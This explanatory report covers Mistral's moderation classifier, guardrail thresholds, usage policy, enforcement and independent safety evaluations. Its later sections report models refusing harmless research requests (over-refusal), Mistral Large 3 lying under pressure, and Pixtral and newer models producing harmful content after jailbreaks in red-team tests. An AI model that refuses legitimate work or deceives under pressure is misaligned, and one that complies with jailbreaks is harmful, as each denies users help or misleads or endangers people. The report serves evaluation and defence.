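- **block_on_error** is true, which stops the request if the classifier itself fails.

Mistral's servers run the classifier on the question before the language model receives it. The moon question scores below 0.0001 in every category, so the model answers as usual. The response contains the answer and all 11 scores, which a developer can store and study later.

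In another example, a message scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, and both thresholds are 0.1. Mistral blocks the request because the sexual content score is over its threshold, even though the self-harm score is not. The developer's software receives error 403, the web's standard code for a forbidden request, along with each category's score and threshold and whether the message violated it.

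These details let the software tailor its response to the type of violation. It can show a crisis line after a self-harm violation and a brief notice after a sexual one.

The block_on_error setting controls what happens when the classifier fails. If it is true, Mistral returns an error and the model doesn't answer, even if the question is harmless. If it is false, the request presumably goes ahead unchecked. A homework helper for children should probably stop working when the classifier fails, while a debugging tool can probably carry on. Mistral sets block_on_error to true in all its examples.

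The ignore_other_categories setting is easier to get wrong. When it is false, the classifier also evaluates categories that the developer didn't list, and the documentation doesn't give their thresholds. Mistral tells developers to set a category to 1 to disable it explicitly. A medical service that lists only sexual content and self-harm should therefore set health to 1 or set ignore_other_categories to true. Otherwise the guardrail may block patients' questions.

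Developers can attach a guardrail to a single request or to an agent, which is a model they have set up with its own instructions and tools. A guardrail attached to an agent applies to every conversation with that agent. A request can have several guardrails, and any one of them can block it.

### Moving a threshold

A threshold of 0.1 may seem low, since it can block messages that the classifier scores as unlikely to be violations. The message that scored 0.3 in Mistral's example would have passed at a threshold of 0.5. Whether it should have passed depends on its content and the purpose of the service.

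Here is an invented example with eight messages. Four are harmful and score 0.92, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.04. The other four are harmless and score 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01. The developer can choose among these outcomes:

| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
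| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.03 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 57% | 100% |

One harmless message scores higher than two of the harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups, and the developer must choose between missing harmful messages and flagging harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends catching as much as possible in clinical tools and child safety, where one miss can be unacceptable, and letting more through on social platforms and in creative tools, where false alarms drive away legitimate users.

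Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, go further and argue that letting less harm through must make a system less useful, by blocking harmless content, degrading answers or slowing them down. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. Their claim holds when only the threshold changes and the classifier stays the same, as in the table. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. If a new version scored the harmless message at 0.02 instead of 0.30, a threshold of 0.2 would block the same two harmful messages and no harmless ones.

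Mistral lets developers set a different threshold for each category, which helps when mistakes in some categories do more harm than in others. A children's service might use 0.05 for sexual content, where a false alarm would only confuse a child, and 0.5 for violence, so that pupils can ask about the Battle of Waterloo. Choosing thresholds takes the same kind of labelled sample as testing a Shieldstral question, and the scores Mistral returns with every answer make that sample easier to collect.

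### Guardrails check only the question

Custom guardrails never check the model's answer. Mistral's tutorial shows why that can be a problem. The user asks Mistral Large to reverse the string "eid dluohs uoy", which looks like nonsense, and the model produces "you should die". When Mistral ran the classifier on the answer, it flagged the text as violent.

A developer who wants to check answers has to call the moderation API separately. Sample code in another Mistral tutorial asks the model for several answers to the same question and scores each one. The code compares the answers by their highest score in any category and picks the one with the lowest. If that score is 0.2 or more, the user gets a fixed apology instead.

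This method can reduce needless refusals, since the user still gets a reply if only one of three answers is acceptable. But picking the lowest score has a drawback when all the answers are harmful. Suppose that the classifier misses one harmful answer in ten and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it misses at least one of three is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

and the software will then choose an answer that the classifier missed. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the real risk probably lies somewhere between 10% and 27%. The method also picks the answer with the lowest score even when all three are acceptable, although another may be more helpful. And the sample code counts all nine categories, so a developer who doesn't adapt it will refuse medical and legal questions along with threats. Mistral tells developers in the code to choose their own categories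 and threshold.

Checking an answer also delays it, as happens with self-reflection, but Artificial Analysis notes that software can often check the question while the main request runs. This difference may be why Mistral limited guardrails to inputs, though it hasn't given a reason.

An early experiment suggests that it is worth checking both the user's question and the model's answer. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which describes a toolkit for adding such checks to chatbots, tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. The model blocked 93% of the harmful requests by itself. With both checks, the system blocked nearly 99% of them and only 2% of the helpful requests. Using both was much more robust than using either alone. These percentages won't carry over to a current service because the model is old and testers had rated the harmful prompts as especially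 harmful.

### What a filter added to Mistral Large

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has measured how output moderation affects the safety of Mistral's models. It released its safety benchmark, AILuminate, on 4 December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). The benchmark covers 12 hazards, from violent crime and suicide to defamation and unqualified advice. The official test has 12,000 unpublished prompts per language, and a group of evaluator models flags answers that break the rules (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*).

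MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for two Mistral models, each with and without a filter on its answers:

| Model | Without output moderation | With output moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 24.11 | Fair | Good |
| Ministral 8B 24.10 | Fair | Good |

Without the filter, the two Mistral models did better than only one other listed system, the open research model OLMo 7B, which got "Poor". With it, they got the same grade as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's two Claude models and Google's small Gemma 2 were among those rated "Very Good". The filter was presumably Mistral's moderation API, because MLCommons set up these configurations according to the developer's instructions. If so, Mistral trained it from Ministral 8B, a small model that got only "Fair" when it answered the questions itself.

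The grades are too broad to show how much harm the filter removed. MLCommons compares each system with a reference that combines the two safest small open models. "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times as many violations as the reference, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many. A system that moved from "Fair" to "Good" could therefore have reduced its violations by anywhere from almost nothing to 83%.

The grades also don't measure how many useful answers the filter blocked. AILuminate counts answers that break its rules, so a system that refused every request would presumably get the best grade. Blocking all tailored medical advice would improve a model's result on the unqualified advice hazard, even if most users wanted that advice and would have been content with a disclaimer. MLCommons used single prompts written for the test, so its results don't cover persistent users or long conversations.

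MLCommons rated Mistral Large with output moderation "Very Good" in French, but it lists no French result without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. In MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a system could also be rated "Very Good" on suicide and self-harm even if it gave unacceptable answers to 11% of the prompts on that hazard.

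These results are two years old and predate the current classifier. They also come from a test of a filter on the model's answers, which custom guardrails don't provide. Kumar and colleagues later tested guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others, but not Mistral's. Artificial Analysis's later comparison, run in partnership with Nvidia, included several of Nvidia's classifiers but none of Mistral's guardrails.

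### When a guardrail is missing or out of date

A guardrail works only if the developer declares it. A company with several products on Mistral's API can forget to add guardrails to one of them, and nothing in that product's responses will show that they're missing. Attaching guardrails to an agent reduces this risk, since new conversations with the agent inherit them. But a request can override the agent's guardrails with its own, so a programmer who loosens them for a test and forgets to restore them will weaken the live product. Older software may need updating, because version 1 of Mistral's Python toolkit doesn't support guardrails.

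Thresholds can also go out of date, because the meaning of a score depends on how Mistral trained that version of the classifier. If the next version gives 0.08 to messages like those that scored 0.3, a threshold of 0.1 will let them through without any error. Mistral warns that it intends to keep improving the model and that custom thresholds may need recalibration. A developer can name a particular version in a guardrail, but Mistral retires versions over time. It released the new classifier on 12 March 2026 and deprecated the old one on 31 March, which left developers 19 days to test new thresholds before official support for the old version ended. Anyone with a rule for dangerous and criminal content also had to replace one threshold with two.

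Deployers who host a model themselves have to add their own filter, and they can't download the current classifier, according to *Mistral Moderation 2603* in LLM Reference, an online model catalogue. They could run Mistral Large 4 on their own machines and send each message to Mistral's moderation API, but a hospital that self-hosts to keep patients' messages in-house would then be sending them to Mistral. Shieldstral avoids this because it runs on the deployer's own hardware.

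## The rules for Le Chat and Mistral's hosted services

Everyone who uses Mistral's chat assistant or API must follow its usage policy, although API developers choose their own guardrails. The policy prohibits much of what Mistral's early models would readily help with, but it applies only to services that Mistral runs.

### Le Chat's launch in 2024

Mistral released Le Chat as a beta on 26 February 2024. Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Le Chat* (2024), described a "tunable system-level moderation mechanism" that would warn users "in a non-invasive way" when they steered a conversation towards sensitive or controversial content.

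"System-level" suggests that the mechanism operated outside the model, so Mistral could adjust it without retraining. A warning is milder than a refusal, since the user may still get an answer. Mistral didn't list the subjects that would trigger a warning or mention blocking anything outright. It said it wanted its models to be "as little opinionated as possible", and light moderation fitted that aim.

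Mistral offered companies more control. It planned "fine-grained moderation mechanisms" for Le Chat Enterprise, which companies could run on their own machines. Mistral later moderated Le Chat with the classifier behind its moderation API.

The rules Mistral wrote for its chatbot, Le Chat, now also apply to an agent that can change software. Mistral renamed the assistant Vibe in 2026, and users kept their conversations and settings. In a sample session on the product page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat)*, Vibe works out how a company's security testers stole its cloud credentials, rewrites the vulnerable code, tests it and submits the fix.

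### What users may not do

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect on 28 November 2025, has ten groups of prohibitions:

| Subject | What Mistral forbids |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | Committing or promoting crimes, including drug dealing, copyright infringement and human trafficking |
| Child sexual abuse material | Generating it or trying to |
| Intimate images | Generating them without the explicit consent of everyone involved |
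| Hate and discrimination | Promoting hatred of protected groups, denying genocides, harassing anyone or celebrating people's suffering |
| Violence and threats | Threatening, inciting or glorifying violence |
| Self-harm | Encouraging it, depicting it graphically or describing methods in detail |
| Fraud and scams | Phishing, financial scams, impersonation and misrepresenting facts or data |
| Misinformation | Deliberately false content, such as false claims about health or elections, and harmful conspiracy theories |
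| Privacy | Generating content that invades someone's privacy |
| Professional advice | Providing financial, legal or medical advice without proper qualification |

Some of these rules depend on the user's purpose. Mistral forbids content that promotes or glorifies violence, so a crime novelist can describe a murder as long as the description doesn't do either. But it lists graphic depictions of self-harm as a violation without mentioning fiction, so a graphic suicide scene in a novel could break that rule.

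The hate clause covers "revisionism or denialism" about the Holocaust and other genocides. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, where Mistral is based. In 2023, Mistral 7B offered arguments for ethnic cleansing. Asking Vibe for such arguments would probably break the clause, but the clause doesn't cover a downloaded copy of Mistral 7B.

Mistral's category of illegal activity also includes some things that are usually legal, such as "military and warfare" and the operation of energy, transport and water infrastructure. Read literally, the clause bars an engineer at a water company from asking Vibe for help with running a treatment plant. Yet Mistral sells to energy companies and, as Stanford CRFM noted, advertises that defence departments in several countries trust it. Such customers can avoid the conflict by running the models on their own machines, where the policy doesn't apply, but those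 who use the hosted services can't be sure how literally Mistral means the clause.

The policy doesn't match the categories of Mistral's moderation classifier. The classifier scores sexual content, but the policy has no general ban on sexual content involving adults, so a high score doesn't prove that someone broke the rules. The policy also bans misinformation, for which the classifier has no category, so a user can break the rules without a high score. Mistral would need other tools or human reviewers to enforce the whole policy.

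### Child sexual abuse material

Mistral responds most strictly to child sexual abuse material. It promises to report all actual or suspected cases to law enforcement and terminate the account. For other illegal activity, it says only that it may report the user.

A separate page, *Child abuse prevention*, commits Mistral AI to principles it adopted with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and other companies. The company says it will check inputs and outputs for abusive content, show prevention messages to people who ask for it, and assess its models for this risk before hosting them. It also promises to include a child-safety section in its model cards.

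These commitments are more specific than the usage policy, and some apply before Mistral releases a model. But the page seems to be a lightly edited template, so it is better evidence of what Mistral has agreed to than of what it has done. Mistral promises to remove certain services from search results, which is a task for a search engine, and it left in the placeholder "insert Thorn resource here".

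### The ban on malware and other changes

Mistral's November 2025 policy had no clause on computer security. Mistral had added one by the end of April 2026, according to *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention*, a record from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Users may not compromise the security of Mistral, its products or any third party, including by "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities", or try to get around Mistral's safety filters.

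The new clause probably changed less than it seems to. The policy already prohibited using malware against someone, because doing so was illegal, and Mistral's consumer terms already prohibited bypassing its moderation. The clause makes these rules explicit for all users, including businesses.

The general clause against compromising third parties leaves some uncertainty for professional security testers. A company that attacks its own server isn't compromising a third party, but a consultant who attacks a client's server with permission might be, if the client counts as one. Mistral's contract for the security-testing variant of Large 4 allows authorised attacks, but the general clause has no such exception.

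Mistral has revised the policy three times since April 2026, and none of these revisions added or removed a prohibition:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Mistral corrected a spelling mistake |
| 11 June 2026 | Mistral replaced "Le Chat" with "Vibe" and changed how it handles reports of violations |
| 3 September 2026 | Mistral added navigation links and a choice of languages |

The June revision slightly weakened Mistral's promise to investigate reports promptly. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) records the new wording, which says Mistral "will take the necessary measures as soon as possible". This no longer mentions an investigation and lets Mistral decide which measures are necessary. People must also now report violations through a web form, whereas before they could send an email.

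ConductAtlas found no substantive change in September. When it last captured the policy, on 21 October, the text still had the June date. The clauses ConductAtlas quotes on illegal activity, child abuse, fraud and deliberate deception match those of 2025.

### Where the policy stops

Mistral applies the policy to the products on its own platform and apps, including Vibe and Mistral AI Studio, its service for developers. The policy covers everything that users, whether people or companies, do in these products and all the content they generate, share or access there.

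The policy doesn't apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open-source models and products. ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* has the same wording from 9 July 2026. These exemptions still stand because the September revision changed only the navigation.

ConductAtlas found no similar clause on any of the 352 platforms it compared. The finding is less remarkable because those platforms include Tinder and Glassdoor, which have no models to download.

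Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require business customers to follow the policy whenever they use Mistral's products on its infrastructure. This includes open-weight models which Mistral hosts, such as Mistral Large 4. Without this requirement, a customer might argue that the exemption for open models also covers the hosted version.

Customers who use a Mistral model through another company's cloud have a different contract. Mistral AI said in its 2024 terms for them that its ordinary terms didn't apply and that it couldn't access their data. It would therefore have had no prompts to monitor, and any checking was up to the cloud provider.

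The exemption doesn't cover audio. Since March 2026, Mistral AI (2026) has required companies that pay for products they run on their own machines to follow the usage policy when they use its audio products. For example, they may not clone a voice without consent. Mistral can audit these customers once a year with ten business days' notice, but an audit is a slow way to discover a cloned voice. Someone who downloads open weights without signing a contract doesn't accept these terms.

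### How Mistral enforces the rules

Consumers must be at least 13 years old. Under Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), minors need a parent's or guardian's permission where the law requires it. Under its *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025), all minors need that permission. Mistral says it will delete accounts that break these rules, but it doesn't explain in the age clauses how it would find them.

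Mistral reserves the right to use automated monitoring on consumers and businesses. In Europe, it may remove or restrict consumers' content that breaks the law or its rules, or that creates a risk for Mistral or others. By May 2026 it had reserved the same right over business customers' content, according to ConductAtlas' *Automated Monitoring and Content Moderation*. The November 2025 business terms provided for monitoring but not for removal.

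Mistral can temporarily suspend or permanently close the account of a user who breaks the policy. Outside the EU, it can do this immediately, and the user can appeal by email. It isn't clear how much of the process is automatic. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that the company doesn't use automated decision-making when it processes personal data. If so, the classifier may flag a conversation, but a person should decide whether to close the account.

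A flag can also affect the user's privacy. People on free, Pro and student plans can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the opt-out doesn't cover conversations that Mistral's automated moderation has flagged. Many people whose conversations are flagged may have done nothing wrong, since false flags can outnumber correct ones. And if someone confides a wish to die, the message may get a high self-harm score without breaking any rule.

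Mistral also relies on reports. It requires business customers to report any content they notice that breaks the policy, and its 2025 terms place the same duty on consumers outside the EU. European consumers may report such content but don't have to.

Mistral's consumer terms forbid people to bypass moderation or test the products for vulnerabilities, and the clause has no exception for researchers. A researcher who used a personal account to measure how easily Vibe can be jailbroken would break the rules. Some moderation may still be optional for consumers. In the non-EU terms, Mistral says it may provide output filters for certain products and that users who switch them off are solely responsible for the result.

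Mistral discloses these methods but not how often it uses them. Stanford CRFM found no figures on violations or penalties, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts Mistral closes each year.

### Monitoring the API

In May 2024, Mistral began storing API customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days to "monitor abuse", according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024). The 2025 privacy policy has the same period, with some exceptions. Mistral keeps Agents API data until the customer closes the account, and chat conversations until the user deletes them or the account.

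Business customers can't simply tell Mistral to stop checking for abuse of its API. European data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. Mistral is normally a processor for its business customers, but ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Abuse Monitoring as Controller* records that Mistral acts as an independent controller when it looks for API abuse.

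A customer can avoid this monitoring through zero data retention, under which Mistral doesn't keep API inputs and outputs after processing them. According to Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?*, the customer must give legitimate reasons, and Mistral decides whether to agree. A hospital or law firm might have a strong case. Once Mistral approves a request, it has to rely on its judgement of the customer because it can't check the traffic later.

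Zero data retention isn't available for the chat assistant, because Mistral needs to store the conversation history. It can cover Vibe's command-line tool, which runs on the user's machine and calls the API, according to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*. So Mistral may store what an employee asks Vibe in a browser but not what they ask through the command-line tool.

Mistral adjusted its safeguards after monitoring how people used the October 2026 preview of Large 4. Its access to stored prompts and outputs would have made this monitoring much easier, though Mistral hasn't described its method.

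Since 5 August 2026, Mistral's consumer terms for people outside the European Economic Area have reserved the API and Studio for business customers, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service*. A hobbyist outside the area who wants to build with a Mistral model now needs a business account, another host or a downloaded copy.

Business customers have further duties when a model falls into the "systemic risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which is meant for the most capable general-purpose models. They must tell Mistral about a serious incident within 48 hours of learning of it and help with safety measures. Mistral may withdraw such a model if it decides the risk has become unacceptable.

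### One medical question by four routes

Suppose a man writes that he weighs 60 kilograms, has kidney disease and takes a blood thinner. He asks how many milligrams of a painkiller he should take each day. The rules that apply depend on how his question reaches the model.

**Vibe.** Mistral's 2025 policy forbids using its products "to provide professional advice without proper qualification". The man is asking for advice rather than giving it, so he probably isn't breaking this rule, although Mistral's examples include "any form of health-related guidance". In its consumer terms, Mistral tells him not to treat the answer as a substitute for a doctor's. The model's training, Mistral's system prompt or a classifier could each prevent the answer. Mistral's classifier has a health category, but Mistral hasn't explained whether a high score in Vibe leads to a block, a warning or nothing. A warning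 would fit Mistral's 2024 description of Le Chat.

**The API without guardrails.** Now the man is using a health app whose developer sends his question to Mistral's API. The usage policy binds the developer, and the rule on professional advice fits this case much better because the app provides advice. If no doctor or pharmacist is responsible for that advice, the developer is probably breaking the policy. But only the model's trained refusals, or instructions in the developer's system prompt, could prevent an answer. Mistral might notice the app later and suspend the developer's account, but the man would already have his answer. If the developer has zero data retention, Mistral is unlikely to notice.

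In the API with a health guardrail, the developer sets the health threshold to 0.2, and the man's question scores 0.9. Mistral's server returns an error without sending the question to the model, and the app can tell him to ask a pharmacist. The same usage policy applies, and the guardrail helps the developer follow it.

The guardrail won't catch everything. If the man asks more generally whether painkillers are safe for people with kidney disease, the question may score below 0.2. The model could then suggest a dose in its answer, which the guardrail doesn't check. A hospital pharmacy would need to switch off the health category, because its staff are qualified to give this advice.

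If a clinic runs the model on its own machines, Mistral doesn't see the questions and its usage policy doesn't apply. The clinic is still bound by the law, the model's licence and its own rules. ITPro reported that Mistral promotes the freedom of self-hosting for security work, where organisations can follow their own policies instead of their AI provider's. The model may still refuse to give dosage advice because of its training, unless the clinic has trained that refusal away. The clinic can also restrict such advice with a system prompt or have Shieldstral check for it. If it does neither and the model doesn't refuse, nothing blocks the answer.

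### Rules for users and rules for the model

The usage policy lists what users may not do with a model, but not how the model should respond when they try. For example, if someone asks Vibe to argue that a genocide never happened, the policy doesn't specify whether the model should refuse, correct the claim or explain why deniers believe it.

Some developers publish a separate document on how their models should behave, often called a model behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Stanford CRFM looked for one covering Mistral Medium 3, a 2025 model, and found no published account of what the model should or shouldn't do. It also found no description of how Mistral wanted the model's answers to come across, such as neutral or cautious. Mistral's usage policy comes closest, with a general principle that technology should be as neutral as possible, but this gives little guidance on how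 a model should answer a question about drug doses.

The chat assistant's system prompt could fill part of this gap. Stanford CRFM found no published default prompt for Medium 3 on any service, which would include Le Chat. It did note that Mistral may have released prompts for other models, such as its reasoning model Magistral. Mistral doesn't appear to have published the prompt that Vibe uses now.

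This makes refusals in Vibe hard to interpret. If the assistant declines to discuss the man's painkiller, he can't tell whether Mistral intended that or the model made a mistake. A researcher trying to count such mistakes has the same problem, because Mistral hasn't published the standard the model is supposed to meet.

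## Independent tests of Mistral's models and disclosures

Mistral measured Large 4's 96.6% refusal rate itself, and only on cyber requests. Since 2025, outsiders have tested Mistral's models on other subjects, including child abuse and virology, and compared them with rivals' models. Nearly all of these tests cover models older than Large 4.

### Enkrypt AI's test of two Pixtral models

The most alarming figures come from the *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report*, published in May 2025 by Enkrypt AI, the company where Kumar and colleagues work. Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. It gave them 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each prompt combined text with an image. The models answered in text, and people helped review the answers.

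In Enkrypt AI's tests of Mistral models, an average of 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, and 90% of the weapons prompts did. Enkrypt AI reported that Pixtral Large was 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child-exploitation content, and that the Mistral models were 40 times as likely to produce weapons content. The testers designed the prompts to get round refusals, so these rates don't show how often the models would answer a plain request.

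The ratios sound more precise than they are. If *p* is Pixtral's rate of harmful answers and *q* is a rival's, the ratio is *p*/*q*, and a small *q* makes it very unstable. Pixtral's rate can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 60 means that the rival's rate was at most 1/60, or 8 of the 500 prompts. The real number was probably lower. If the 68% covers all 700 prompts, the Pixtral models' rate on the child-exploitation prompts was about

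$$\frac{0.68 \times 700 - 0.90 \times 200}{500} \approx 59\%$$

or roughly 300 harmful answers, which would leave about five for each rival. With three from a rival the ratio would have been 100, and with ten it would have been 30.

Enkrypt AI's own weapons figures vary in this way. It gives the ratio as 40 in its summary and 18 in its account of the test, without explaining the difference. Pixtral gave harmful answers 90% of the time, so a ratio of 40 means a rival gave four or five harmful answers out of 200, and a ratio of 18 means it gave ten. The rates are more useful than the ratios, because a model that gives harmful answers to most such prompts has a serious problem whichever ratio is right.

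Enkrypt AI had a commercial reason to find a problem, since it sells the remedies it recommends, context-aware guardrails and continuous monitoring. It withheld nearly all the prompts and answers, which was responsible given the material but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. It published two pairs of answers, heavily redacted. The models gave detailed content in both pairs, and in the child-exploitation pair they also warned that the acts were illegal. A grader who gave credit for the warnings would have reported a lower rate.

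Mistral responded that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and was working with Thorn, the child-protection group. The policy lets Mistral close the accounts of people who ask for prohibited material, but it doesn't make a model refuse. Enkrypt AI accessed Pixtral 12B through Mistral's platform, so if Mistral was checking inputs and outputs there, the checks didn't stop the answers.

### What 30 prompts can establish

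In 2026, an independent researcher ran a much smaller test on newer Mistral models, using 30 of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark and the benchmark's published grader. The models ranged from the Ministral family and Large 3, both released in December 2025, to Medium 3.5, released in May 2026. For comparison, the researcher also tested five open models of 8 to 26 billion parameters, including ones from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

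When asked plainly, Ministral 8B refused 77% of the requests. Small 4 and Medium 3.5 refused between 93% and 97%, about the same as the comparison models. The researcher concluded that Mistral's baseline had improved in its recent releases.

With 30 prompts, each answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points. Ministral 8B refused 23 requests, and the best newer result corresponds to 29. A standard 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 30 runs from 59% to 88%, and for 29 out of 30 from 83% to 99%. The intervals overlap, so the improvement is plausible but the test doesn't establish it. Only a few prompts cover each subject, so the test also can't show whether a model is weak on one of them.

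The same researcher then repeated the requests with a simple jailbreak. On StrongREJECT's harm scale of 0 to 1, Small 4 and Medium 3.5 had scored 0.03 to 0.04 on the plain requests. With the jailbreak, every Mistral model in the test scored between 0.45 and 0.51, while the comparison models averaged about 0.04. Thirty prompts are enough to detect a difference that large, but the test doesn't show how the models would respond to other jailbreaks, and it included no leading closed models. If the result holds up, Mistral trained its newer models to refuse plainly worded dangerous requests but didn't make those refusals hard to bypass.

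### Large 3 against seven rivals

The broadest comparison is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected results for Mistral Large 3 and seven other companies' models in May 2026. The rivals were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max. All scores in this table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

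| Benchmark | What it tests | Mistral Large 3 | Seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly harmful requests | 0.91 | 0.81–1.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Hostile probing | 0.90 | 0.89–0.99 |
| HarmBench | Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.47 | 0.68–0.99 |
| XSTest | Balance of helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.94 | 0.46–0.97 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.14 | 0.00–1.00 |
| AIR-Bench | Refusal across 314 kinds of risk | 0.40 | 0.77–0.94 |
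| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, privacy and other qualities | 0.50 | 0.57–0.62 |

Large 3 did reasonably well on plain requests and badly on jailbreaks, the same pattern as in the 30-prompt test. It scored 0.91 on SimpleSafetyTests, far better than Mistral 7B did in 2023, when it gave unsafe answers to almost half of the same 100 requests without a safety prompt. This comparison is rough because the graders differed.

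The first five benchmarks make up Stanford's HELM Safety suite, on which Large 3 averaged 0.67, the lowest of the eight models. That ranking depends on the bias test, BBQ, which counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so a model can fail by formatting its answer wrongly. Guessing among BBQ's three options would score about 0.33, so Gemini's 0.00 and Mistral's 0.14 are more likely to reflect formatting than prejudice. But Gemini's published average excludes its zero, while Mistral's includes the 0.14. Without BBQ, Large 3 averages about 0.80 and Gemini 0.87, and GLM 5.1 falls to last place with 0.77.

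No such adjustment explains Large 3's result on AIR-Bench, which measures the share of 5,694 requests that a model appropriately refuses. Large 3 refused 40%, and the next-lowest models refused 77%. It scored 0.21 on system and operational risks, such as cybersecurity, where the lowest rival scored 0.70, and 0.27 on societal risks, such as surveillance, where the lowest rival scored 0.79. Some of the institute's figures here are inconsistent, since Gemini's average of 0.77 is lower than each of its four component scores, but an error of that size wouldn't close Mistral's gap.

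AIR-Bench takes its categories from government regulations and AI companies' own policies. Mistral's score therefore partly measures how far it declined to adopt other companies' rules, as one would expect from a company that leaves restrictions to its customers. But the categories also include child sexual abuse material and privacy violations, which Mistral's own usage policy forbids.

The institute also reported results from six benchmarks run by the Center for AI Safety, where lower scores are better. Mistral had the worst average, 69.3, followed by DeepSeek at 60.2, while Claude averaged 34.8. On hazardous expert-level virology questions, Mistral was close to most of the field. Large 3 scored 100, which presumably means that it refused none of them. DeepSeek also scored 100, Gemini and Qwen each scored 99.5, and GPT-5.5 scored 84. Only Grok, at 43.9, and Claude, at 42.3, scored far lower.

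Two of the other benchmarks measure problems that a moderation filter wouldn't fix. Large 3 had the worst score, 58.6, on the one that tests whether pressure can make a model lie, while GPT-5.5 scored 9.9. On the one that counts needlessly harmful acts in text adventure games, Large 3 scored 19.5, slightly better than both Claude and GPT-5.5. These differences aren't visible in a single average of all six benchmarks.

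### The overall grade of F

Seven experts used this evidence, along with material on governance and planning, to grade nine companies for the Future of Life Institute. Mistral came last with an F and a score of 0.33, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with a C+ and 2.66. The institute found that Mistral had published no safety framework by 3 June 2026 and recommended that the company improve its weak benchmark results.

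The grade is a poor measure of how permissive Mistral's models are. Only one of its six subjects includes tests of the models, and that subject also covers user privacy and military use. In another, existential safety, the institute assesses each company's plans for controlling far more powerful AI. The institute also counts whether a company answered its survey, which Mistral didn't, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute about the dangers of AI will lose marks for that even if its models refuse every harmful request. The benchmark scores are better evidence because each benchmark tests something specific.

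### Ten languages and two anonymous models

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union have tested a Mistral model too, but they didn't publish its score. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including French, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

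On average, "Model A" gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and "Model B" 73.7%. Mistral's model therefore gave unacceptable answers to about 15% or about 26% of the prompts, depending on which one it was. The report lists both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, but Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, so the institutes may have tested a smaller Mistral model under that name.

Some of their findings apply to both models. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks got through most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English prompts produced worse answers than prompts in some other languages.

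Vij and colleagues also compared the human annotators' grades with a language model's grades for the same answers. The grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 8.3% of the French ones. Most often, the grading model had rated as acceptable an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. HELM Safety uses language models to grade four of its five benchmarks, so a model that habitually adds a warning before it complies could score better there than it should. However, the disagreement was smaller in English, the language of most benchmarks.

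### Tests of over-refusal

AIR-Bench's prompts all describe real policy violations, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026) shows how misleading that can be. It tested leading models on biological research prompts of varying risk and ranked them by a measure called Youden's *J*. In its simplest form, with *H* and *F* again standing for the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses,

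$$J = H - F$$

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.05, while one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.55. In the study, Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a *J* near zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher *J*.

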